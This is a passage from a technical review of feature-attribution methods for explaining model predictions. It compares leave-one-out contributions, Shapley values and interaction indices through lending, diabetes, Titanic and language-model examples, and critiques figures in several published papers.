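The standard method did worst, with about 5 times the variance of LIME and 26 times that of SHAP. The models' predictions had an average variance of only 0.00017, so here the contributions varied much more than the predictions. Part of the gap may come from methods with larger contributions, which tend to have larger variances. The cut-offs may also be a cause. If a house's value is close to a cut-off, new data can move the cut-off to the other side of that value, and the contribution then compares the house with the opposite group.

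The fast version probably did best because, in ordinary regression, its contributions keep the same relative sizes in every case. An explanation that hardly depends on the individual case will be very repeatable.

When the explained output was the probability of being below a threshold, the standard method wasn't perfectly stable, even with the model and calibration data fixed. Its average variance was 0.0048, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Löfström and colleagues attribute this to predictions close to the threshold, where a tiny change in the predicted value can change the probability a lot.

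In its other extensions, the group examined different qualities. In *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2024) tested how well calibrated the probabilities are with more than two classes, and used examples to show how the explanations can help users decide what to trust. In a 2024 paper on fairness, Helena and Tuwe Löfström calibrated separately for groups defined by potentially biased attributes. The uncertainty increased significantly, as one would expect when each calibrator has fewer cases to learn from.

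The original paper left to future work any tests of how users perceive the explanations in real settings. Helena Löfström's 2023 doctoral dissertation includes user studies, according to the abstract on the calibrated-explanations citation page. User studies can't establish that a contribution is accurate, as Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment shows, but they are the right way to test whether people discount a contribution when its bounds are wide.

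## The view that contributions mislead when features interact

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a method that computes contributions by changing one feature at a time, much as Calibrated Explanations does but without calibration. They and Erik Štrumbelj then raised an early objection to this approach and proposed a replacement in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009).

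Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, someone who knows logic can still tell that the answer is 1, so both values seem irrelevant when considered one at a time. But if both are hidden, nobody can be sure of the answer.

They expect serious errors wherever features are redundant, meaning that any one of several is enough for the prediction. The developers of an R package that includes the 2008 method accept this criticism in *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, which describes the method as fast but liable to miss explanations "expressed redundantly in the model".

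The replacement looks at every subset of the features instead of one feature at a time. In the 2009 version, the researchers retrained the classifier on each subset. This is a drawback for faithfulness because the explanation describes the newly trained models, not the one in use. The 2010 version keeps the original model and averages its output over all possible values of the missing features, weighting each value equally.

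### Two lending models

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no features, a missed payment and a low income, to give a probability of default of either 0.1 or 0.9. An AND version of the model gives 0.9 only if both features are present, while an OR version gives 0.9 if at least one is. An applicant has both features.

| | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only one present | 0.1 | 0.9 |
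| Neither present | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out contribution of each feature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum of the two contributions | 1.6 | 0 |
| Gap between both and neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If these are the calibrated probabilities, Calibrated Explanations gives exactly these contributions, because a yes/no feature has only one alternative value. The two features together raise the probability by 0.8 in each model, but their contributions add up to 1.6 under AND and 0 under OR.

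Add-one contributions have the opposite problem. They measure how much the probability rises when one feature is added to an applicant with neither, so each feature gets 0 in the AND model and 0.8 in the OR model.

The zeros are probably more harmful than the double counting. Suppose the OR model also adds 0.03 for a short job history, and an applicant with all three features gets 0.93. The leave-one-out contributions are 0 for the missed payment, 0 for the low income and 0.03 for the job history. A lender who took the principal reasons for a refusal from this list would name the job history and omit the real reasons, which are the missed payment and the low income.

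A feature's contribution can also be zero because another condition isn't met. In the AND model, an applicant with a missed payment but a normal income gets 0.1. Removing the missed payment leaves the probability at 0.1, so its contribution is 0. A feature that the model never uses also gets 0, so a reader can't tell the cause from the number alone.

### Where the interaction goes

The AND and OR results follow from a general formula. Let N be the set of all features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others are replaced independently. So v(N) is the actual prediction, and v(∅) is the average output when every feature is replaced.

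Now let m(S) be the part of the output that belongs to the features in S jointly and to no smaller set. For one and two features,

m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

Larger sets work the same way: take v(S) and subtract the parts that belong to all its smaller subsets, including m(∅) = v(∅). This is always possible for any model, and by construction

v(S) = sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S.

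Štrumbelj and Kononenko define their interaction terms like this, and game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend.

A leave-one-out contribution is v(N) minus v(N without i). The first term includes m(S) for every set S. The second includes only the sets that don't contain feature i. Everything else cancels, so

leave-one-out contribution of i = sum of m(S) over all S that contain i.

An add-one contribution is v({i}) − v(∅), which is just m({i}).

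In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove both results as part of a larger classification of explanation methods. They call leave-one-out contributions "full" effects and add-one contributions "pure" effects. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for leave-one-out contributions in neural networks by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series.

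With v(∅) as the output when both features are absent, the lending models have these parts:

| | m(missed payment) | m(low income) | m(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND model | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| OR model | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Under AND, each feature's leave-one-out contribution is 0 from the feature alone plus 0.8 from the interaction. Under OR, it is 0.8 from the feature alone minus 0.8 from the interaction. Leave-one-out contributions therefore include each interaction in full, once for every feature that takes part, while add-one contributions leave interactions out.

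An interaction between two features therefore appears twice in the list, and one between three features appears three times. Fumagalli and colleagues use a model that shows both, with the output

x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3,

where the features are independent and average 0. If all three equal 1, the output is 5, compared with an average of 0. The leave-one-out contributions are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. The add-one contributions are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. The surplus of 3 in the leave-one-out list comes from one extra copy of x1x2 and two extra copies of x1x2x3.

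The two kinds of contribution can even have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative add-one contribution because by itself it makes the text look slightly more negative. Its leave-one-out contribution is positive because in this sentence it softens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

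### What this means for the diabetes patient

The formula applies exactly to the standard version of Calibrated Explanations. There, the "model" is the classifier and calibrator together, the group average for glucose is v(N without glucose), and the replacement values are the ones the method selects. The formula doesn't apply to the fast version, which never changes the patient's data.

So the 0.11 for glucose is the separate effect of glucose plus every interaction that involves glucose, and the same is true of the −0.07 for age. The doctor can't separate these parts, because very different models give the same list. The table shows two invented models that match the published contributions and have no interactions other than the one shown.

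| | No interaction | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| m(glucose) | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| m(age) | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| m(glucose, age) | 0 | −0.04 |
| Contribution of glucose | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Contribution of age | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Joint effect of both | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Replacing both glucose and age would distinguish the two columns, because the average probability would be 0.56 in the left one and 0.52 in the right. But the standard list contains only single changes. With n features it uses n + 1 of the 2ⁿ values of v(S), which for eight features is 9 out of 256. The method therefore needs little computation, but it can't isolate the interactions.

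The size of an interaction depends on the replacement values too. In the table of m values for the lending models, the replacement for "yes" was always "no". If each replaced feature is instead "yes" half the time, m(both) in the AND model falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and each leave-one-out contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The two contributions then add up to 0.8, which is still more than the gap between the prediction and the average, now 0.6.

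### Mistaking a leave-one-out contribution for a main effect

Researchers still confuse the two kinds of contribution. To separate each feature's "main effect" from its interactions, *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) defines the main effect as the prediction minus the average prediction when that feature is shuffled. This is a leave-one-out contribution, so it includes all the feature's interactions, although Oh describes it as "isolated from any interactions with other variables". In the AND model, each feature would have a main effect of 0.8 (if the replacement is always "no"), even though neither has any effect without the other.

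The mistake carries over to the interaction score. Oh takes the change in the prediction when both features are shuffled and subtracts the two "main effects". This gives 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 for the AND model and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the OR model. In the paper, a negative score means that the features suppress each other, and a positive score means that they work together. The printed formula therefore gives AND the score for suppression and OR the score for synergy, which is backwards. In terms of m, the score is minus the sum of m(S) over every set that contains both features.

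Another paper by the same researcher, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026), has the right definitions. It computes both the add-one contribution (the "standalone effect") and the leave-one-out contribution (the "in-context effect"), and calls the difference the interaction effect. Computing these effects requires four kinds of input: the actual case, the case with one feature replaced, another case from the data, and that other case with the one feature copied into it.

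Comparing a feature's add-one and leave-one-out contributions can reveal interactions. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0, the other features have made it unnecessary or blocked it. To distinguish redundant features from blocked ones, Oh also checks how much of the lost effect the remaining features produce without it. In tests with known answers, this identified the redundant features in 74% of cases and the blocked ones in 76%. A feature whose two contributions are equal may still interact with others, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

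### Are the contributions wrong or just easy to misread?

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful explanation. It should assign each feature all of its separate effect, assign each interaction only to the features involved in it, and give those features shares that add up to the interaction. Leave-one-out contributions satisfy the first two principles but violate the third, because they assign the whole interaction to every feature involved.

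One of their examples is a model that recognises a study room. Its output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If all three are present, the output is 5. The leave-one-out contributions are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, which add up to 9.

Whether this makes the contributions unfaithful depends on what they are supposed to mean. Removing the lamp does lower the output by 2, and removing the book lowers it by 5. The third principle matters only if someone treats the contributions as shares of a total, and the developers of Calibrated Explanations tell users not to add them up. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off one debt would change the decision needs the leave-one-out answer, which is correctly "no" under the OR model.

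This defence works better for AND than for OR. Not adding up the contributions avoids the double counting, but it doesn't reveal the two hidden reasons in the OR model. A contribution of zero shows that changing the feature by itself would make no difference, but readers will easily take it to mean that the feature played no part, which the method doesn't test. This distinction matters for a lender that has to give its principal reasons.

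### The boy on the Titanic

Gosiewska and Biecek illustrated this objection with a real example in *iBreakDown* (2019, revised 2020). They trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and it gave one boy a 0.964 chance of survival. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, an earlier method by Mateusz Staniak and Biecek.

Break Down sets the features to the boy's values one after another and records how the average prediction changes at each step. The contributions always add up to the prediction minus the overall average. But if the model has interactions, the contributions depend on the order of the features, because each m(S) goes entirely to whichever feature in S comes last. In the AND model, the second feature gets all of the 0.8, and in the OR model the first one does. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*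 (2018), which introduced Break Down, accepts that some information about a non-additive model will be lost.

These are the published contributions for the boy, with their sums added:

| Method | Age | Sex | Class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Break Down, one order | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Break Down, another order | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

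The methods produce contributions that differ even in sign. Gosiewska and Biecek conclude that it isn't clear which explanation to trust, and that interactions may cause these differences.

Part of the disagreement may come from errors in the table. The SHAP row and both Break Down rows should each sum to the prediction minus the average, but one Break Down row sums to −0.04 instead of 0.56. The −0.66 in that row is probably a misprint for −0.06, which would make all three sums equal.

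The LIME row is strange too. In it, being male raises the boy's chance of survival by 0.41, although women on the Titanic were much more likely to survive than men. All three LIME contributions have the opposite sign from SHAP's. This would happen if the LIME numbers described the probability of death, so the contrast between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence about interactions.

The difference between the two Break Down orders is more convincing. With −0.06 in place of −0.66, the numbers fit an average prediction of 0.40 and two orders that both begin with sex:

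- Being male lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.21. The boy's age then raises it to 0.48, and his class raises it to 0.96.
- Being male lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.21. The boy's class then lowers it to 0.15, and his age raises it to 0.96.

Travelling in the boy's class slightly lowered the predicted chance for males in general, but greatly raised it for a young boy. Given that he was male, age and class together added 0.75. Age alone added 0.27 and class alone subtracted 0.06, which leaves an interaction of 0.54.

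The last feature in each order gets its leave-one-out contribution, because all the others already have the boy's values. If the model has only these three features, a leave-one-out explanation with the same replacement values would therefore give age 0.81 and class 0.48. These add up to 1.29, but their joint effect is 0.75. The difference of 0.54 is the interaction, which the sum counts twice.

Gosiewska and Biecek draw many random orders and measure the spread of each feature's contribution, which they call "explanation level uncertainty". The spread shows how strongly a feature interacts with the others. Calling it uncertainty is a little misleading, because the forest is fixed and each contribution is correct for its own order. As Sarpong and Commey emphasise, explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

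### A score for pairs

Their remedy, iBreakDown, first computes the add-one contribution of every feature. It then computes a score for every pair of features by subtracting their two add-one contributions from their joint effect. This score is the m({i, j}) from the formula above. With "no" as the replacement value, the score is 0.8 in the AND model and −0.8 in the OR model, so its sign distinguishes the two models.

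The method next sorts the features and pairs by the absolute size of their scores and works down the list, adding an entry to the explanation only if none of its features has appeared yet. It then calculates contributions in that order, as Break Down does, treating each selected pair as a single item.

iBreakDown can therefore include a pair only if its interaction is at least as large as both of the separate effects. If age has an effect of 0.30, class has an effect of 0.05 and their interaction is 0.20, age comes first in the list and the pair can no longer be added. This rule keeps explanations short, but it omits many interactions of moderate size. It can also select a negligible interaction if neither feature has much effect alone.

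### How often the benchmark found interactions

To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 public data sets with yes/no outcomes. On each data set, they trained a random forest and three boosted-tree models with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees has no interactions. Depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 allows them among three. They explained 50 cases for each model on each data set, which gave 5,600 explanations.

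They report that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, and conclude that additive explanations aren't reliable enough. But their detailed results, which list the number of interactions found for every data set and model, add up to much less:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
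| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
| All four | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

For the three models that can have interactions, the share is 1,831 of 4,200, or 44%. It isn't clear where the 71% comes from. The closest figure is 73%, the share of data set and model combinations (82 of 112) in which at least one of the 50 explanations had an interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek also write that their method found interactions in the majority of explanations, but this is true only for the random forests, and there it is a slight majority.

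The 15% for the additive model is also a problem, because these cases look like false alarms. Four data sets account for 192 of the 205 cases. On the spam e-mail data, iBreakDown found four or more interactions in every explanation of the additive model, but none for the model with depth 2.

Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data, but their algorithm sets a feature to the same value in every row before it averages. If the output is a sum of separate effects, this shifts the average by the same amount whatever the other features are, so every pair scores zero even when features are correlated. Two other causes seem more likely. Boosted classifiers usually add their terms in log-odds, and turning the sum into a probability can create interactions. Tiny rounding errors could also raise a pair's rank when neither feature has any effect.

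The general pattern, that the method found more interactions in models that could contain more, is still believable. The method also passed a check on an artificial data set, the second of the "Monk's problems", where the models that allow interactions predicted much better. It found interactions in all 50 explanations for the random forest and for depth 3, in 18 for depth 2, and in none for the additive model.

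The benchmark includes a diabetes data set, probably the same one as in the running example. On this data set, iBreakDown found interactions in 24 of 50 explanations for the random forest, 8 of 50 for boosted trees of depth 3, and none for the other two models. So the diabetes patient's contributions could be safe to read separately with one classifier and misleading with another, even if both learned from the same records.

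The counts don't show how large the errors from ignoring interactions would be, because an interaction of 0.01 between two minor features counts as much as the interaction of 0.54 for the boy on the Titanic.

### Newer evidence on size

Oh's comparison of add-one and leave-one-out contributions comes closer to measuring the size of interactions. Across six data sets and six types of model, interactions made up between 42% and 79% of the explained effect. These figures are probably too high. The calculation averages standalone effects over the comparison cases before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects can cancel, but it takes the absolute values of interactions before averaging, which prevents this. Oh also notes that individual comparisons with tree models often show interactions that aren't there.

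The medical insurance results are easier to interpret. A random forest predicted people's yearly charges, and smoking had the largest effect. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the interaction with their other features added $7,198 on average to the effect of smoking. For smokers with a lower index, it subtracted $8,804. The add-one contribution of smoking is the same for every smoker, apart from sampling error, so the leave-one-out contribution differed by about $16,000 between the two groups. This difference is clearly large, although the heavier group had only seven people.

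For each smoker, a leave-one-out list would correctly show about how much the prediction would change if smoking were left out, but not that this amount depends on weight. The entry for body-mass index would include the same interaction again.

Oh's results also give a rough idea of how often the problem in the OR model occurs. Oh labelled how each feature acted in each prediction for random forests on four data sets, and kept 812 labels that were fairly certain and where the feature had a noticeable effect. In 170 of them (21%), the other features made the feature partly or wholly unnecessary, or blocked it. In those cases, the feature's leave-one-out contribution is smaller than its effect by itself.

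Correlated features don't automatically cause this. When Oh added a near-copy of a feature to the data, the trained models relied mainly on one of the two. XGBoost used the copy so little that the copy counted as inactive in 72% of cases. A near-zero contribution for the copy then describes the model accurately, even though the copy contains almost the same information as the feature the model uses.

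## The view that interactions should be divided among features or shown separately

Double-counted and hidden interactions have two main remedies. One keeps a single number per feature but divides each joint effect among the features involved, as Shapley values do. The other gives joint effects their own entries in the explanation.

### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way for a team to divide a payoff its members earned together. In an explanation, the features are the team, and the payoff for a set S of features is v(S), the model's average output when only the features in S keep their actual values. Shapley's method is to add the features one at a time, record how much v changes with each addition, and average each feature's changes over every possible order.

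With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, i comes first in a third of the orders, so its effect when no other feature is present has a weight of 1/3.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, list five properties, or axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

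- **Efficiency:** The contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅). This is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** Two features that always change the output by the same amount get equal contributions.
- **Dummy:** A feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** If one model's output is the sum of two others, so are its contributions.
- **Monotonicity:** If a feature always adds at least as much in one model as in another, its contribution is at least as large there.

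Covert and colleagues use Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each feature across a whole data set, but the same axioms apply to a single prediction.

They also determine what happens to an interaction. The output is a sum of joint effects m(S), so by linearity we can treat each one as a small model of its own, which outputs m(S) if every feature in S is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside S never change that output, so they get 0. The features in S are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and the shares have to add up to m(S). Each feature in S therefore gets m(S)/|S|, and

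Shapley value of i = sum of m(S)/|S| over all S that contain i.

Averaging over random feature orders gives the same result, because a joint effect appears only when the last of its features is added, and each of the |S| features is equally likely to be last.

A leave-one-out contribution is the same sum without the division by |S|. The wine and the allergy tablet each had a leave-one-out contribution of 40 points. Each has a Shapley value of 25 points, which is the 10 points it adds alone plus half of the 30-point interaction. The two Shapley values add up to 50 points, which is how much the wine and the tablet together raised the chance of dozing off.

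Shapley values also fix the worst problem in the lending example. In the OR model with a short job history, the leave-one-out list included only the job history. The Shapley values are 0.4 for the missed payment, 0.4 for the low income and 0.03 for the job history, so a lender who used them to choose the principal reasons would choose the right ones. Covert and colleagues make a similar argument about measuring feature importance across whole data sets.

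### Three models with the same Shapley values

Dividing the interactions among features makes the contributions add up correctly, but it hides whether and how the features interacted. In the AND model, each feature gets half of the 0.8 joint effect, or 0.4. In the OR model, each gets its own effect of 0.8 minus half of the 0.8 overlap, which is also 0.4. A third model with no interaction, which adds 0.4 for each feature, gives the same contributions.

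| | AND model | OR model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default with neither feature | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With only one | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out contribution of each feature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Completeness holds in all three columns, so you can't tell which model you have by checking the sum. If an applicant with both features cleared the missed payment, the probability of default would fall to 0.1 under AND and to 0.5 under the additive model, but it wouldn't change under OR. The leave-one-out contributions give this effect correctly for all three models. Reading the Shapley value of 0.4 as the effect of clearing the payment is right only for the additive model.

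But Shapley values can differ between models that have the same leave-one-out contributions. The last section had two invented models for the diabetes patient, one with no interaction and one with an interaction of −0.04 between glucose and age. Both gave leave-one-out contributions of 0.11 and −0.07. If only these two features change, the Shapley values are 0.11 and −0.07 for the model without the interaction, but 0.13 and −0.05 for the other. Any method that gives one number per feature will give the same list for many different models, and the choice of method only determines which models share a list.

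Splitting an interaction equally can also change the sign of a feature's contribution. For the boy on the Titanic, given that he was male, his class alone lowered his predicted chance of survival by 0.06 and his age alone raised it by 0.27, with an interaction of 0.54 between them. If each feature takes half of the interaction, class contributes −0.06 + 0.54/2 = +0.21. This is a reasonable division of credit, but his class raised the prediction only because he was a child.

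The contributions can also be treated as a formula for predicting v(S). Covert and colleagues explain that Shapley values give the additive formula with the smallest squared error under a particular set of weights. These weights force the formula to be exact when all the features are present and when none are. For an applicant with one of the two features, the formula predicts 0.5 for both lending models, but the AND model gives 0.1 and the OR model gives 0.9. Even the best additive formula is therefore wrong by 0.4 in each case, in opposite directions.

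A cheap improvement is to print both numbers for each feature. The leave-one-out contribution minus the Shapley value is

sum of m(S) × (1 − 1/|S|) over all S that contain i.

This is 0.4 under AND, −0.4 under OR and 0 under the additive model, so the pair of numbers distinguishes the three models. The list is only twice as long, but it doesn't show which features interact with each other, and positive and negative interactions can still cancel.

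All of this takes v(S) as given. Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods, because different ways of treating an absent feature generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated. The axioms determine how to divide a joint effect, but its size depends on v.

### Reporting the joint effects

An explanation can show an interaction separately instead of dividing it among features. A complete list, with one entry for every m(S), would lose no information.

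Showing interactions separately can make the list too long. With eight features, the list has 255 possible entries, or 36 if it stops at pairs and 92 if it stops at groups of three. A data set with 38 features, like the software-engineering one in the Fast Calibrated Explanations experiments, has 703 pairs and 8,436 groups of three.

If the list stops at pairs, something has to happen to the effects of larger groups. Several methods, called interaction indices, keep completeness by dividing those effects among the entries that remain:

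- **Shapley interaction values** give each pair its average interaction over the possible sets of other features. The entry for a single feature is its Shapley value minus half of every pair it belongs to.
- **n-Shapley values**, by Bordt and von Luxburg, extend this to groups of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, with n = 2 they are Shapley interaction values, and when n equals the number of features they are the complete list of m(S).
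- **Faith-Shap**, by Tsai and colleagues, chooses the entries that predict v(S) with the smallest squared error, using the same weights that make Shapley values the best additive formula.
- **The Shapley-Taylor index**, by Sundararajan and colleagues, leaves the entries for smaller groups equal to m(S) and puts all the leftover effects into the largest groups it reports.

The model that Fumagalli and colleagues used, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, shows how these indices differ. Each feature equals 1 in this example and has an average of 0, so the total to explain is 5. Every index in this table gives values only to single features and pairs.

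| Entry | All m(S) | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction values | Faith-Shap | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| All three | 1 | – | – | – | – |

Apart from rounding, every column sums to 5. Shapley interaction values and Faith-Shap agree with three features, but they can differ with four or more. All the indices that stop at pairs give x1 and x3 a joint entry. The model has no term for those two alone, so the entry is a share of the three-way effect. A pair's score can therefore be clearly positive solely because of a third feature that isn't listed in the entry. The ambiguity of Shapley values remains, but only for interactions among three or more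 features. If the model has none, all three indices give exactly m(S).

Shapley residuals keep the list short by adding only one number to each Shapley value. This residual measures how much of the feature's effect an additive division can't represent. In the AND model, the missed payment adds 0 if income is normal and 0.8 if it is low, so a single contribution of 0.4 matches neither case. The residual is zero exactly when a feature adds the same amount whatever the others are. A nonzero residual shows that a contribution hides an interaction, but its size is the same for the AND and OR models, so it doesn't show which kind of interaction.

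Besides the number of entries, the amount of computation can be a problem. Shapley values, residuals and interaction indices all depend in principle on every v(S), and each v(S) is itself an average. Computing exact values for the diabetes patient with the replacement values from Calibrated Explanations would take 4⁸ = 65,536 versions of the patient, because each of the eight features could have its actual value or one of three replacements. The ordinary contributions need only 24 altered copies. A computer can still manage 65,536 predictions from a random forest, but each extra feature multiplies the number by four.

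### Interactions in language models

Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, because each word or sentence of the input is a feature. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive contributions, which is odd for two negative words. The positive meaning comes from the combination, and masking only "never" turns the model's rating from positive to negative.

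Earlier interaction indices check every group up to a chosen size, so in practice they stop at about 20 features. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features because it relies on most interactions being close to zero. It works roughly like this:

1. Mask many different sets of words, chosen according to a mathematical pattern, and record the model's output for each.
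2. The pattern makes the interactions add up in batches. Since few of them are large, many batches contain only one large interaction.
3. Shift the pattern and repeat. Whether a batch's total changes sign depends on which words are in its large interaction, so a series of shifts identifies the words. SPEX decodes the series with an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from a noisy channel.

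SPEX's interactions are Fourier coefficients, which aren't quite the same as m(S). They measure an interaction against the average over all possible masks rather than against a fully masked input. For the two-feature AND model, the joint coefficient is 0.2, the same as m(both) when each replaced feature is "yes" half the time.

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by masking random parts of the input and checking how well the explanation predicts the model's output. Their score is

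R² = 1 − (squared error of the explanation) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

R² is 1 for a perfect explanation and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The AND model outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for the four combinations. The Shapley values with their baseline predict 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so their R² is 1/3. An additive formula with a freely chosen baseline can reach at most 2/3. Adding the joint term brings R² to 1.

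SPEX beat single-feature methods by up to about 20% in tests of this kind on movie reviews and two question-answering data sets. On short inputs, where checking every group of features was still practical, indices that included larger groups were about as faithful as SPEX, but the computation they needed grew quickly. For finding the most influential words in movie reviews, SPEX was not clearly better than methods that stop at pairs, so pairs may capture most of what matters in some tasks.

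SPEX needs tens of thousands of model calls to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, the smaller groups within it usually do too, such as the pairs among three words. In 20 samples from a movie-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one input from a top interaction were themselves top interactions. Boosted trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from the masks, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

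On four data sets, ProxySPEX's explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than the best single-feature lists, which came from using LASSO to fit an additive formula directly to the model's outputs on masked inputs. LASSO is a fairly demanding baseline, since Butler and colleagues report that SHAP can score below zero on such tests. One reason may be that Shapley values have to match the model's output exactly on the complete input and the fully masked one, while the random masks in the test hide about half of the input. With more model calls, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO stopped, as one would expect if LASSO's remaining error comes from interactions.

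Butler and colleagues removed the features that each method identified as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's features changed the output over 20% more than removing LASSO's. This removal test is relevant to choosing the principal reasons for a decision because it tests whether a method finds features that are important together.

The gains depend on having enough model calls. With the number of calls Butler and colleagues allowed in their removal test, SPEX beat LASSO only on the movie reviews. An interaction method that estimates too many terms from too few calls can be less faithful than a simple list of single-feature contributions. ProxySPEX also depends on the hierarchy. In an exclusive-or model, which gives a high output when exactly one of two features is present, the joint coefficient is large but both single-feature coefficients are zero. That interaction would probably be hard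 for boosted trees to learn from a limited number of masks.

These experiments used fairly small models, such as DistilBERT and versions of Llama with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, so either could in principle explain a classifier and calibrator together. The size of the gain might differ there, because the movie-review experiments explained a log-odds score, not a calibrated probability, and the same model can have different interactions on the two scales.

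An explanation can both divide interactions among features and show them separately. Butler and colleagues point out that anyone who has a good list of joint terms can calculate Shapley values and the other common indices from it. The joint terms can't be recovered from the Shapley values.

### Conjunctive rules in Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations reports joint effects through conjunctive rules, which join two or three of its ordinary conditions, such as "glucose above 106.5 and age at most 30". In their paper on regression, Löfström and colleagues call it a shortcoming that each ordinary rule covers only one feature, and offer conjunctive rules to counteract it.

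Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.explanations.explanation* contains the calculation for a pair:

1. Take the sampled values stored with each of the two rules, for example three glucose readings and three ages.
2. Make a copy of the patient for every combination. Three values for each feature give nine copies, and a rule with three features would have 27.
3. Compute the calibrated probability and its interval for each copy, and average them.

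If the copies contain replacement values like those behind the ordinary contributions, the joint contribution is the patient's probability minus this average. It answers the question of how different the prediction would be if both glucose and age were different. In terms of joint effects, it is

joint contribution of i and j = sum of m(S) over all S that contain i, j or both.

This isn't the interaction between glucose and age, because it also includes their separate effects. If the two don't interact at all, their joint contribution is still 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.04. To isolate the interaction, subtract the joint contribution from the sum of the two ordinary ones:

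interaction = contribution of i + contribution of j − joint contribution.

Subtracting the joint contribution from the sum of the ordinary contributions leaves one copy of each shared effect, because the ordinary contributions count it twice and the joint contribution counts it once. For the diabetes model without an interaction, this gives 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. For the diabetes model with an interaction, where replacing both features lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.52, it gives 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. For the lending models, it gives 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 under AND and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 under OR. Oh's formula mistakenly subtracts in the other direction, which reverses the signs.

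Even then, the result includes any interaction of the pair with further features. The corresponding formula for three features adds the three single contributions, subtracts the three joint contributions of pairs, and adds the joint contribution of all three, so a user would need seven numbers to get one three-way interaction.

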